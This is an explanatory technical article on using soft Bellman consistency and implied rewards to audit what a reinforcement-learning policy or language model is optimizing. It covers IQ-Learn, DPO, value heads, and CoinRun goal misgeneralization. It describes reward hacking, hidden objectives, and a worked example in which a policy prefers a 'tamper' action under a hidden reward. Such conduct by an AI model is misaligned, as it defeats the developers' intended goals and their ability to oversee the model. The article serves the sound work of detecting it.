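# Soft Bellman consistency as a test of what a policy is optimizing

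## The soft Bellman equation and the consistency check

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule assigns a number to the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it for game-playing programs, robot controllers, and the later stages of training large language models. They choose the scoring rule, but they do not know whether the trained system has come to pursue what they meant the rule to reward. The system may score highly in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking) or competently pursue some other goal once conditions change (goal misgeneralization).

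Soft Bellman consistency is a mathematical relation that might help reveal what a policy is optimizing. Many training runs produce both a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts the score still to come. For one common type of training objective, the two must satisfy this relation exactly if training has fully succeeded. Someone with access to both can test whether the relation holds and, where it fails, work out what scoring rule would have made it hold. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a complete test on a large language model, so the arguments for and against it rest on theorems, partial tests and related methods.

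### States, actions and values

A reinforcement learning problem has states s (the situations that can arise), actions a, and a reward r(s,a), the number earned by taking action a in state s. After each action the environment moves to a next state s′, perhaps at random. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

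Later rewards are often discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, interprets this to mean that every action has probability 1 − γ of leading to a dead state where nothing further happens. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full.

The value V(s) is a policy's expected total from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total when the policy starts by taking action a in state s, so Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the possible next states s′.

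Actor-critic training learns a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its value (the critic) together. After the policy acts for a few steps, an update makes the actions taken more likely if the rewards exceeded the critic's prediction and less likely if they fell short. A second update moves the prediction toward what happened. The critic's purpose is to make the policy's updates less noisy. In a neural network, the critic is often one more output on top of the layers that also produce the action probabilities, so it is called a "value head".

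### Where the softmax comes from

Under the plain objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action, and its probabilities then disclose nothing about how much worse the others are. Entropy regularization changes this. It pays the policy a bonus for staying random, so that training maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − β log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

The term −log π is large for improbable actions, and its average is the entropy of the policy. The weight β is the training temperature. (The sampling temperature T, which divides a finished model's log-probabilities when it generates output, is a different number.)

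The optimal policy follows from a short calculation at a single state. Suppose the Q of every action is known, and let the probabilities p(a) maximize Σ p(a)[Q(a) − β log p(a)] while summing to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This happens only when Q(a) − β log p(a) is the same number for every action. Call that number V. Solving for p(a) gives p(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/β), and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one then determines V. Restoring the state,

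V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Together with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], the first line is the soft Bellman equation, and V is the soft value, which is the expected reward plus the entropy bonus from s onward. It is called "soft" because the log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation to the maximum. With n actions, the log-sum-exp is at least the largest Q and at most β log n above it, so it approaches the maximum as β shrinks to zero.

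Economists derived the same formulas from different assumptions. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that an agent who likes randomness for its own sake behaves identically to one who picks the best option after private random shocks to each option's payoff, if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Softmax choices therefore don't prove that a system values randomness.

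Language-model training usually swaps the entropy bonus for a penalty on drifting from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) under the policy. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, show that this amounts to keeping the entropy bonus and adding a multiple of log π_ref(a|s) to the reward. The formulas become

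V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Some papers put the reference term inside Q, which makes the equations look like the entropy version again. Several papers write τ for β, and Kang uses β for the discount factor.

### The theorem and the implied reward

Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and writing out Q gives the one-step consistency condition:

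V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = r(s,a) − β log π(a|s).

In *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved that the optimal policy and its soft value satisfy this condition for every state and every action, including actions the policy almost never takes. They also proved the converse, which makes a test conceivable. For a known reward, if a pair (π, V) satisfies the condition everywhere, π is the optimal policy and V is the optimal soft value.

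To prove the converse, we solve the condition for π(a|s) and sum over actions. Since probabilities sum to one, V must satisfy the soft Bellman equation. For γ < 1, applying that equation once to two different value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size, so only one function can solve it. This argument fails when γ = 1. If V solves the condition, so does V + 5, because the 5 cancels between s and s′. For tasks of bounded length, fixing the value of a finished episode at zero and working backward from there makes the solution unique again.

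How strong the converse is depends on the kind of regularization. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) replaces the usual entropy with a variant that lets the policy give some actions zero probability. With this variant, a policy that passes the corresponding test is only guaranteed to be within β/(1 − γ) of the optimum.

The one-step conditions can also be combined along a sequence of actions. The intermediate values cancel, leaving an equation that relates the values of the first and last states, the rewards between them and the log-probabilities of the actions. The 2017 theorem holds for any path, no matter how the actions were chosen. Path consistency learning, the training method introduced with the theorem, adjusts a policy and a value function until the two sides of the equation agree on recorded paths.

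All of this takes the reward as given. To use the relation as a probe, solve it for the reward instead. The implied reward of a policy and value function is

r̂(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

or, for training with a reference policy,

r̂(s,a) = β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The soft Bellman residual is r̂(s,a) − r(s,a), where r̂ is the implied reward and r is the stated reward, the one the developers say or believe they trained on. If the residual is zero everywhere, then by the theorem the policy is optimal for the stated reward. A positive residual means that the policy and value function are consistent with a higher reward for that action than the stated one. Any policy with nonzero probabilities has an implied reward when paired with any value function, so the existence of r̂ is not in itself a finding.

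When the environment is random, the formula needs the average of V over possible next states, but each recorded transition contains only one of them. Squaring residuals computed from single transitions therefore overstates the inconsistency on average, because the result includes the variance from sampling the next state.

### A two-state example

This example uses the entropy version with β = 1 and γ = 1. In the starting state s0, the action "short" ends the episode with reward 1, and "long" gives reward 0 and leads to s1. In s1, "finish" ends the episode with reward 2, and "tamper" ends it with reward 0.

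We compute the values backward from s1, where each action's value is its reward. This gives V(s1) = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 and π(finish) = exp(2 − 2.13) = 0.881. In s0, "short" has value 1 and "long" has value 0 + V(s1) = 2.13, so V(s0) = log(e¹ + e^2.13) = 2.41 and π(long) = 0.755.

| State | Action | Stated reward | Q | Probability | Implied reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | short | 1 | 1.00 | 0.245 | 1 | 0 |
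| s0 | long | 0 | 2.13 | 0.755 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | finish | 2 | 2.00 | 0.881 | 2 | 0 |
| s1 | tamper | 0 | 0.00 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |

For "long", for instance, the implied reward is log 0.755 + 2.41 − 2.13 = −0.28 + 0.28 = 0.

When the policy reaches s1, it tampers about 12% of the time, which is the optimal rate under the stated reward at this temperature. At β = 0.5, the optimal rate would be under 2%. How often a policy does something bad is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β.

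Now suppose the policy tampered half the time. The condition for "finish" would require V(s1) = 2 − log 0.5 = 2.69, and the condition for "tamper" would require V(s1) = 0 − log 0.5 = 0.69. No value function can meet both, so at least one residual is nonzero whatever the critic outputs. The theorem needs the condition to hold for each action separately because the two errors could cancel in an average over actions.

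The example also shows how easily the test can give a wrong result. V(s1) = 2.13 consists of 1.76 in expected reward and 0.37 in entropy bonus. The critic in the standard actor-critic method that Nachum and colleagues compare with their own predicts only reward, so it would converge to 1.76 here. Both actions in s1 would then show a residual of −0.37, although the policy is exactly optimal. The form of the penalty also matters. Training on the same task with a KL penalty toward a reference that picks each action half the time lowers the optimal π(long) from 0.755 to 0.607. The longer route involves an extra decision, which can earn more entropy bonus, but a KL penalty can't add to the expected return, so that route becomes less attractive. Running the check therefore requires knowing which objective, β and reference the training used.

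### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) fits this into the scheme by treating all the text so far, including the prompt, as the state and the next token as the action. The transition appends that token to the text. The discount is normally left out, so γ = 1. The model's next-token probabilities are the policy, so the policy does not need to be estimated.

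Appending a token is deterministic, so E[V(s′)] is just V(s′), and a single transcript is enough to compute the implied reward of each token in it. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that when the policy uses tools, transitions remain deterministic only if a tool's output depends on nothing but the preceding history. If a web search returns different pages on different days, the calculation again requires an average over next states.

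In many training runs the stated reward arrives only at the end, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For every earlier token the consistency condition then reduces to

β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = V(s′) − V(s).

If training has made a token more likely than it was under the reference model, the predicted value should rise when that token appears, by β times the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. With β = 0.1, the value should rise by 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, for a token that has become ten times as likely. This requirement is demanding, and an investigator can test it token by token.

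Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) used the relation for training in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*. Their method, OREO, fits a language model and a separate value network to the KL form of the condition, with a reward for correct final answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way scored 52.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. So it is possible to train a policy and value network toward consistency at this scale. The result is weaker evidence about auditing, because the training reward was known and the loss itself pushed the residuals down. A small residual on similar problems would mostly show that training had reduced the loss.

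Most models do not come with that guarantee. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), one of several recent papers to restate this limit, notes that a token's log-ratio equals its soft advantage (Q − V, before the token's own KL cost) divided by β when the policy is soft-optimal, but an arbitrary model need not be soft-optimal. The paper also points out that a verdict on the whole answer does not determine how credit divides among its tokens. The model may also have no value head. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares several responses to each prompt instead of using a critic, and Zhang's method needs neither a critic nor a group of responses. To test a model trained without a critic, an investigator would first have to train their own value function and then test the policy against it.

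### Three questions and three views

"What is this policy really optimizing?" runs together at least three questions, and the consistency check stands in a different relation to each.

One question is whether the policy is optimal for a known reward. The theorem gives a clean criterion for this, which has been partially tested on a real language model. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on simple web tasks under six "harnesses", meaning the prompts, tools and control code that connect a model to its task. The tasks were small enough to solve the soft Bellman equation exactly, so they could compare the model's log-probabilities with the true optimum. The mean squared error fell by 69% to 90% over training, on held-out tasks as much as on training tasks. The comparison used no value head, and log-probabilities determine only the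 differences in value between actions in the same state.

In their next experiment, they reversed the order of the fields in the model's input. This left every optimal decision unchanged, but the model's most probable action changed in about half the states and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A model found to be near-optimal for a given reward with one input format may therefore not be near-optimal with another.

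It is harder to determine which reward explains the policy when the stated one is in doubt. This is the question that matters for hidden objectives, and the theorem cannot be used to answer it, because it applies only to a given reward. The implied reward is a candidate, but the main dispute is whether it is the right one or one of many that would fit equally well.

The policy may also pursue no reward in any useful sense, and be a set of habits that happens to score well. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility with other tools. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a given goal and constructs, for each attainable level of success, the most random policy that reaches it. The resulting measure reflects how unlikely it is that the observed policy succeeded by accident. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares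 an agent's moves on a grid with optimal ones, changes the grid without changing its difficulty, and probes the network's internal activations for information about the goal. The paper notes that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. A large soft Bellman residual is similarly ambiguous, because it could come from a different objective or from incomplete training.

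There are three competing views of what the check can show. The first is that the action probabilities are enough. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a language model is always optimal for some reward, and inverse soft-Q learning tries to recover rewards from policies on a similar basis. The second is that the probabilities give only relative scores within each state, and the value head supplies the absolute level. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) gives the algebra behind this view, in which any two of the optimal policy, the soft Q and the soft V determine the third. The third view is that consistency identifies no objective without outside assumptions, such as the known reward of one action in every state.

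## The view that a policy's action probabilities already contain a reward

People who infer goals from behavior usually have no value function to consult, so they look for goals that would make the behavior sensible. The view that action probabilities are enough comes from this tradition. On this view, the probability a policy assigns to each action already reflects the reward that action leads to, and the soft Bellman equation converts these probabilities back into a reward. If that is right, an auditor does not need the value head.

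### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward that explains demonstrations by an "expert", which may be a person or a trained program. A long-standing difficulty is that such rewards are too easy to find. If we assume only that the expert is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because every policy is optimal under it.

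Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes instead that the expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write the problem with β = 1 as

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − ( E_π[r] + H(π) ),

where H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy. The inner step is entropy-regularized reinforcement learning on a candidate reward. The outer step changes the reward so that the expert's behavior scores better relative to that policy. In practice, a penalty on the reward keeps it from growing without limit.

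With an entropy bonus, a zero reward no longer makes every policy optimal. Its optimal policy is the most random one available, so it can't explain an expert with systematic preferences. How often the expert picks a worse action also shows how much lower that action's Q is. At β = 1, if the expert picks one action e (about 2.7) times as often as another, its Q must be exactly 1 higher. With a KL penalty instead, the reference policy is optimal under a zero reward, so any departure from it is evidence of some reward.

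### How IQ-Learn turns a Q-function into a reward

Solving a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward is expensive. IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) avoids this by searching over Q-functions instead of rewards. For a policy π and any function Q, define

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) ]

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)].

T^π is the inverse soft Bellman operator. It subtracts the value of what comes next from Q, which leaves the reward.

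For a fixed policy, this operator is a bijection: each Q corresponds to exactly one reward and each reward to exactly one Q. To see why, let P be the matrix that averages over the next state and the policy's next action. Then r = Q − γP(Q − log π), and rearranging gives

Q = log π + (I − γP)⁻¹ (r − log π).

The inverse matrix exists because γ < 1. We can therefore search over Q without losing any candidate reward or adding a spurious one.

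The change of variables pays off because the inner problem now has a known answer. For a given Q, the best policy is the softmax of Q, and V(s) becomes log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The reward plus entropy that this policy collects also simplifies. The values of intermediate states cancel, and only the value of the starting state is left. What remains is one maximization over Q:

J(Q) = E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] ) ] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

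The expression inside φ is the reward implied by Q. Training raises it for the expert's actions, while the last term holds down the value of the starting states, so raising every reward does not increase J. The concave function φ penalizes extreme rewards. Garg and colleagues often use φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α sets the strength of the penalty. J is concave and has a single maximum. Once training reaches it, the reward of a transition is Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

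The reward at the single maximum depends partly on the penalty φ, so having a single maximum does not by itself establish what the expert wants. With the quadratic φ, that reward is 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E), where ρ and ρ_E are how often the learned policy and the expert take that action in that state. A φ derived from the reverse KL divergence gives a formula with the logarithm of the same ratio. The same demonstrations therefore yield different rewards under different penalties, and they do not determine which penalty to use.

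A small example in the paper shows why recovering a reward can be more useful than copying the action probabilities. An expert demonstration runs for 100 steps and never enters a certain state, although the same first action leads there half the time. A program that copies the expert's choices learns the wrong action for that state and earns an average reward of about 50. IQ-Learn takes account of where actions lead, so it finds the action that returns to a state the expert visited and solves the task. A reward can thus predict behavior in states the demonstrations don't cover, which an auditor would also want it to do.

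On standard test environments, the Pearson correlations between IQ-Learn's recovered rewards and the true ones were 0.99 for CartPole (balancing a pole), 0.99 for Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah (a running robot) and 0.67 for the video game Pong. Two earlier imitation methods, GAIL and SQIL, reached 0.90 and 0.72 on Hopper. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy IRL and was more than three times as fast.

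These are good results under favorable conditions. The Hopper experts were trained with soft actor-critic, an entropy-regularized method, so the assumption about expert behavior was close to true. The Hopper correlation also compares only episode totals, so a method that assigned reward to the wrong steps but got the totals right would score just as well. Garg and colleagues add that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards do not simply carry over to an environment with different dynamics.

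### Language models as Q-functions

A language model's last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A soft-optimal policy is likewise a softmax of Q/β. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q (with the factor β absorbed), which makes the model optimal for whatever reward the soft Bellman equation then gives. IQ-Learn's proof that rewards and Q-functions match one to one needs a discount factor below 1, which language-model training normally lacks. Rafailov and colleagues prove a version without this requirement by using the fact that a text ends. No future value remains at the last token, so Q equals the reward there, and the proof can work backward one token at a time.

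Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It scores an answer by β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference model, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The policy serves as its own reward model, so DPO does not need a separate one.

The best argument for doing without a value head comes from adding up the implied reward over a complete answer y to a prompt x. The intermediate values cancel, and a finished answer has no future value, so

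R(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. If the policy is soft-optimal and we know β and the reference policy, we can therefore calculate the difference in reward between two complete answers from their probabilities alone. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has made a flattering answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference policy and a blunt answer half as likely. The flattering answer's reward must then have been higher by 0.1 × log 40, or about 0.37, whatever the developers believe they rewarded. A value head would add only the location of the reward within each answer and the constant V(x) for each prompt.

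Everything here hangs on soft-optimality, and the calculation can't test it.

Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that token-by-token scores derived from a policy's probabilities are meaningful. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They then altered a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing a $38,000 offer to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The scores changed mainly at the altered words, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but it is a color-coded example rather than a measurement.

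They also searched for answers that the trained model found especially likely, keeping five candidates at each step. This raised by 10–15% the rate at which GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than the ones people had preferred. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and their quality fell, as usually happens when a search optimizes a flawed reward too strongly. This supports reading likelihood as a reward and suggests that the reward here favored length, which nobody had asked for.

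However, the scores have no natural zero. The average of β log(π/π_ref) over tokens the reference model would produce is −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the summarization runs, the scores of preferred and rejected answers both fell during training while the gap between them grew. An auditor who sees a negative score therefore can't conclude that training penalized that token.

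### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extend the idea to models that have had no reinforcement learning. They start from a form of IQ-Learn's objective for a fixed body of text:

max over Q: Σ [ Q(s,a) − β log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β) ].

The bracket is β times the log-probability that a softmax of Q/β gives to the token that came next. Maximizing it is ordinary next-token prediction, so the logits of any model trained that way are a solution. The soft Bellman equation turns these logits into a reward, β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′), which the paper calls endogenous. The "expert" here is whoever wrote the training text, so the reward is high for whatever such people tend to write.

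The logits are only one of many solutions, though. Adding 5 to every logit in one state raises both terms in the bracket by 5 and leaves the objective unchanged. IQ-Learn's own objective for fixed data also has a term for the square of the implied reward, which ties the Q-values of one state to those of the next. Li and colleagues' version lacks this term, so nothing in training favors one solution over another.

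They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same expert policy, so they make no claim about the distance between their reward and the true one, even when the expert's policy is known perfectly. Instead, they show that when two answers are compared, the true and inferred preference probabilities differ by at most βHε/2, where H is the answer's length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any log-probability. Since this difference cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if βHε is below 2. For a 1,000-token answer at β = 1, every log-probability error must therefore be below 0.002.

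The method did better in practice than one would expect from that bound. On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%. The best of the trained reward models in the comparison, from Skywork, averaged 70.1%, and the best of three other methods that needed no training averaged 64.6% with the same base model. The endogenous reward scored much higher than Skywork's model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but lower on math, code and safety. On the hardest pairs it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

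What does this say about hidden objectives? Rather little, I think the formulas show.

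## The view that a value head and a policy together reveal the objective

The action probabilities of a soft-optimal policy don't determine the soft value of each state, so they aren't enough to identify which action earned the reward. A value head outputs one number per state. On this view, that number is the missing soft value, so anyone with both outputs can calculate the reward.

### One reward for every policy and value function

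Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the theorem behind this idea. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any discount γ below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy and v its soft value:

r̂(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is the implied reward. By construction, it is the only reward for which π and v satisfy the one-step consistency condition for every action. Nachum and colleagues proved the converse, so under that reward π is optimal and v is its soft value. Cao and colleagues proved a similar result for tasks of fixed length whose final value is known, which is the case that matters for texts and the two-state example.

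Counting the unknowns makes the theorem less surprising. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The value function supplies the other n, one for each state. Cao and colleagues write that "the optimal policy gives us no direct information about the value function", but the two together determine the reward completely.

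Actor-critic programs seem to come with both a policy and a value function. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post that compares the critic to the brain's dopamine system, argues that a critic head could be a much simpler interface for reading and editing a system's values than the rest of the network. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* also focuses on understanding the function the critic implements, but says researchers are very far from being able to read it out of the network's internals. Computing the implied reward seems to avoid that problem, since it needs only the critic's outputs.

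A commenter on the dopamine post objects that a person's reward system would respond strongly to heroin, yet the person may not want it. The commenter attributes that aversion to the actor, which learned it over a lifetime. The post's author replies that the critic trained the actor, so the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors". That is a large exception for an auditor, who is looking for those errors. Both posts also concern systems that plan by using the critic to score predicted outcomes, whereas in ordinary actor-critic training the critic takes no direct part in choosing an action.

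Any function v yields an implied reward, so the auditor can recover the policy's own reward only by using the soft value function for that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" and stresses that it is not a second agent. The critic measures the return under the reward supplied in training. If the policy is optimizing a different reward, the value head gives the wrong values for this calculation.

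### A policy with a hidden reward

In the two-state example, β = 1 and γ = 1, and the stated reward gives 1 for "short", 0 for "long", 2 for "finish" and 0 for "tamper". Suppose the policy is soft-optimal for a hidden reward that gives 3 for "tamper" and otherwise matches the stated reward. The policy might have preferred tampering before this round of training, and training might have stopped before removing that preference.

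The policy's own soft values are V(s1) = log(e² + e³) = 3.31 and V(s0) = log(e¹ + e^3.31) = 3.41. The policy therefore tampers with probability 0.731 and takes the long route with probability 0.910. The optimal rates under the stated reward were 0.119 and 0.755.

If the value head gave these values, the check would work perfectly. The implied reward of "tamper" would be log 0.731 + 3.31 = 3, and the others would be 2, 1 and 0. The auditor would see a residual of 3 on tampering and 0 everywhere else.

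A soft critic trained on the stated reward converges to different values. In s1 the policy earns 0.269 × 2 = 0.54 on average, plus 0.58 in entropy bonus, so V(s1) = 1.12. The same calculation one step earlier gives V(s0) = 1.41. This critic accurately predicts how much stated reward and entropy bonus the policy will collect.

| State | Action | Hidden reward | Probability | Implied reward with this critic | Residual |
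|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | short | 1 | 0.090 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| s0 | long | 0 | 0.910 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| s1 | finish | 2 | 0.269 | −0.19 | −2.19 |
| s1 | tamper | 3 | 0.731 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

"Tamper" has an implied reward 1.00 higher than "finish", which matches the preference in the hidden reward, although the stated reward puts it 2 lower. An auditor could calculate this difference from the action probabilities alone, as log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00. Both actions end the episode, so V(s1) enters both implied rewards equally and cancels when we compare them. The value head affects only the level of the implied rewards, which is too low by 2.19.

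In s0, the value head affects the comparison between actions and makes it wrong. The hidden reward for "long" is 1 lower than for "short", but the implied reward is 1.19 higher. The policy takes the long route because it leads to a state where tampering gives a reward of 3, but the head assigns that state a value of only 1.12. The formula attributes the unexplained part of the preference to the action "long" itself. An auditor would then report a suspicious preference for long routes, even though the hidden and stated rewards are identical in s0.

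This error would lead to bad predictions if, for example, someone changed the environment so that "long" ended the episode at once. A policy optimal for the hidden reward would then choose "short" 73% of the time, but someone using the implied reward would predict "long" 77% of the time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a related mistake, in which a reward learned from human choices mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a step toward something else. In the paper's small example, a policy optimal for the mixed reward does very badly on the true one, and even a slight mixture can be enough to cause this. The wrong levels and the false signal here are an instance of potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the policy.

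The value head would hold the right values if a fault in the scoring program gave a reward of 3 for tampering during training. The head would learn to predict those rewards, and the implied reward could expose a fault that the developers had missed. The hopeful reading is therefore most plausible when the rewards given in training differ from those the developers believe they gave. Even then, anyone with the training logs could look up the rewards directly. The check is weakest when the policy pursues something that training never rewarded.

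### Why the average residual is zero

With an accurate soft critic, the residuals along any policy's transcripts average to zero, and a two-line proof shows this. A hidden objective therefore doesn't raise the average, even if the policy keeps choosing actions that objective favors. This means averaging doesn't get around the wrong levels.

The soft value of any policy, optimal or not, is its average reward plus entropy bonus now and its discounted soft value later:

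V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − β log π(a|s) + γE[V(s′)] ].

Since the probabilities sum to one, we can move V(s) inside the sum and rearrange:

Σₐ π(a|s) [ β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − r(s,a) ] = 0.

The bracket is the soft Bellman residual. Its average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is therefore zero in every state. In s1, for example, 0.731 × 0.81 − 0.269 × 2.19 ≈ 0. The derivation uses only the definition of V, so it holds whatever the policy is optimizing.

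A nonzero average is therefore evidence about the critic or about the auditor's assumptions. A critic that predicts reward without the entropy bonus gives an average of −β times the policy's entropy, which is −0.58 in s1. If training used a KL penalty and the critic's predictions leave it out, the average is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is positive whenever the two policies differ. Treating that positive average as a sign of hidden reward would produce a false positive for almost every model changed by reinforcement learning.

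Old data can cause the same problem. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* points out that a value function fitted to stored transcripts matches the policy's own soft value only if that policy produced the transcripts, and reweights the data to compensate. Suppose we fit V(s1) without reweighting to transcripts in which each action occurs half the time. Then V(s1) is 1.81, the residuals become +1.50 and −1.50, and their average under the policy's actual probabilities is 0.69. The critic's error shifts the average, but the gap between the two residuals is still 3.00.

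That gap is where the information lies. With an accurate critic, the residual of an action equals

β log π(a|s) − ( Q(s,a) − V(s) ),

where Q and V describe what this policy collects under the stated reward. The residuals differ across actions when the policy's preferences fail to match the stated reward's advantages. To see this, an auditor needs residuals for actions that the policy did not take. In a language model these are cheap to calculate: append a token the model didn't choose and run the value head on the resulting text. But such texts may be unlike anything the head saw in training, and its accuracy on them is a separate question.

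The KL divergence from the policy to a softmax of Q/β summarizes the disagreement in a state as one nonnegative number, so disagreements can't cancel. In s1, Q is 2 for "finish" and 0 for "tamper", and the divergence is 1.01. Multiplied by β, it equals the soft value the policy would gain by choosing optimally in that state, which is 2.13 − 1.12 = 1.01. In s0 the divergence is 0.34, even though the hidden reward changes nothing there. Both divergences are positive because the policy is not optimal for the stated reward, but neither shows which action has the hidden reward.

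### The CoinRun actor and its critic

Two experiments have compared trained policies with their own value outputs. Both found the kind of disagreement that an auditor would have to interpret, though neither calculated implied rewards.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. They used PPO, a common actor-critic method, with one network feeding both a policy head and a value head. In every training level, the coin lay at the right end next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When they put the coin elsewhere, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

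The researchers then averaged the value head's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. This supports examining value heads, because the program appeared to be pursuing the coin on the training levels, while the value head's output separately indicated that its predictions depended on something else.

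The actor and critic had not learned the same thing, though. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The critic's output peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training, and fell once the character moved on. If the policy had been seeking the states that the critic scored highest, the character would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to assign high value to being near the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal.

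The soft Bellman equation supports a more cautious reading. A value function should be high just before a step that collects a reward and low just after it. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic's output falls from 9 to 3 as the character passes through the wall, and that the policy was almost certain to move right. With γ = 0.999, the discount used in training, the implied reward for that step is about 9 − 3 = 6. A single reward for stepping right at the wall can therefore explain the outputs of both heads. There was such a reward during training, since that step reached the coin. The actor and critic are inconsistent only if we assume that passing through the wall earns no reward.

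The disagreement may have come from a different goal or from a poor critic. Reaching the coin ended the training episodes, so the program had no experience of the space beyond the wall, and the critic's output there is extrapolation. At the wall itself, the critic failed because conditions had changed, and it predicted a reward that had reliably come in training but no longer did. The policy may have had a goal of its own, but a simple habit of moving right would also have carried the character through the wall 114 times. The experiment does show that the critic was a bad guide to the policy, since an auditor who took the critic's peak for the policy's goal would have predicted that the character would stop at the wall.

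### AlphaZero's policy and value heads

AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, allows a cleaner comparison because we know the true value of every position in simple games. Its network has a policy head that proposes moves and a value head that predicts the result. Before each move, a tree search uses both to look ahead. Training then shifts the policy head toward the moves the search ranked highly and the value head toward the actual result. The training objective doesn't require the two heads to agree.

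*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) measures how far AlphaZero's value head and policy disagree. It converts the predicted values of all positions one move ahead into move probabilities with a softmax, then calculates the KL divergence from AlphaZero's policy to these probabilities. Since no reward arrives before the end of a game, the value of the next position serves as Q, and the result resembles the divergences of 1.01 and 0.34 in the two-state example.

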